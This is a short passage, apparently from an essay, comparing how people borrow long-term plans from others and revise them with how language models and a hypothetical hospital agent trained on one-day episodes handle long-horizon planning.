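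Much of a long human plan comes from other people. A medical school sets the order of courses and examinations, and older doctors can describe each stage. A student can follow this ten-year path without working out why its stages come in that order. Language models get similar help from text, so the human case gives some reason to think that knowledge from other people can partly replace personal experience. To measure how much, researchers could ask first-time project managers to forecast each month's results, give half of them detailed accounts of similar projects, and compare both groups with experienced managers.

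People can also change their plans. A doctor who dislikes surgery after a year can move to another specialty, so the original choice didn't have to be right for the next forty years. The hospital agent could revise its plan too, but it trained on one-day episodes, so it got no practice at noticing that a month was going badly.
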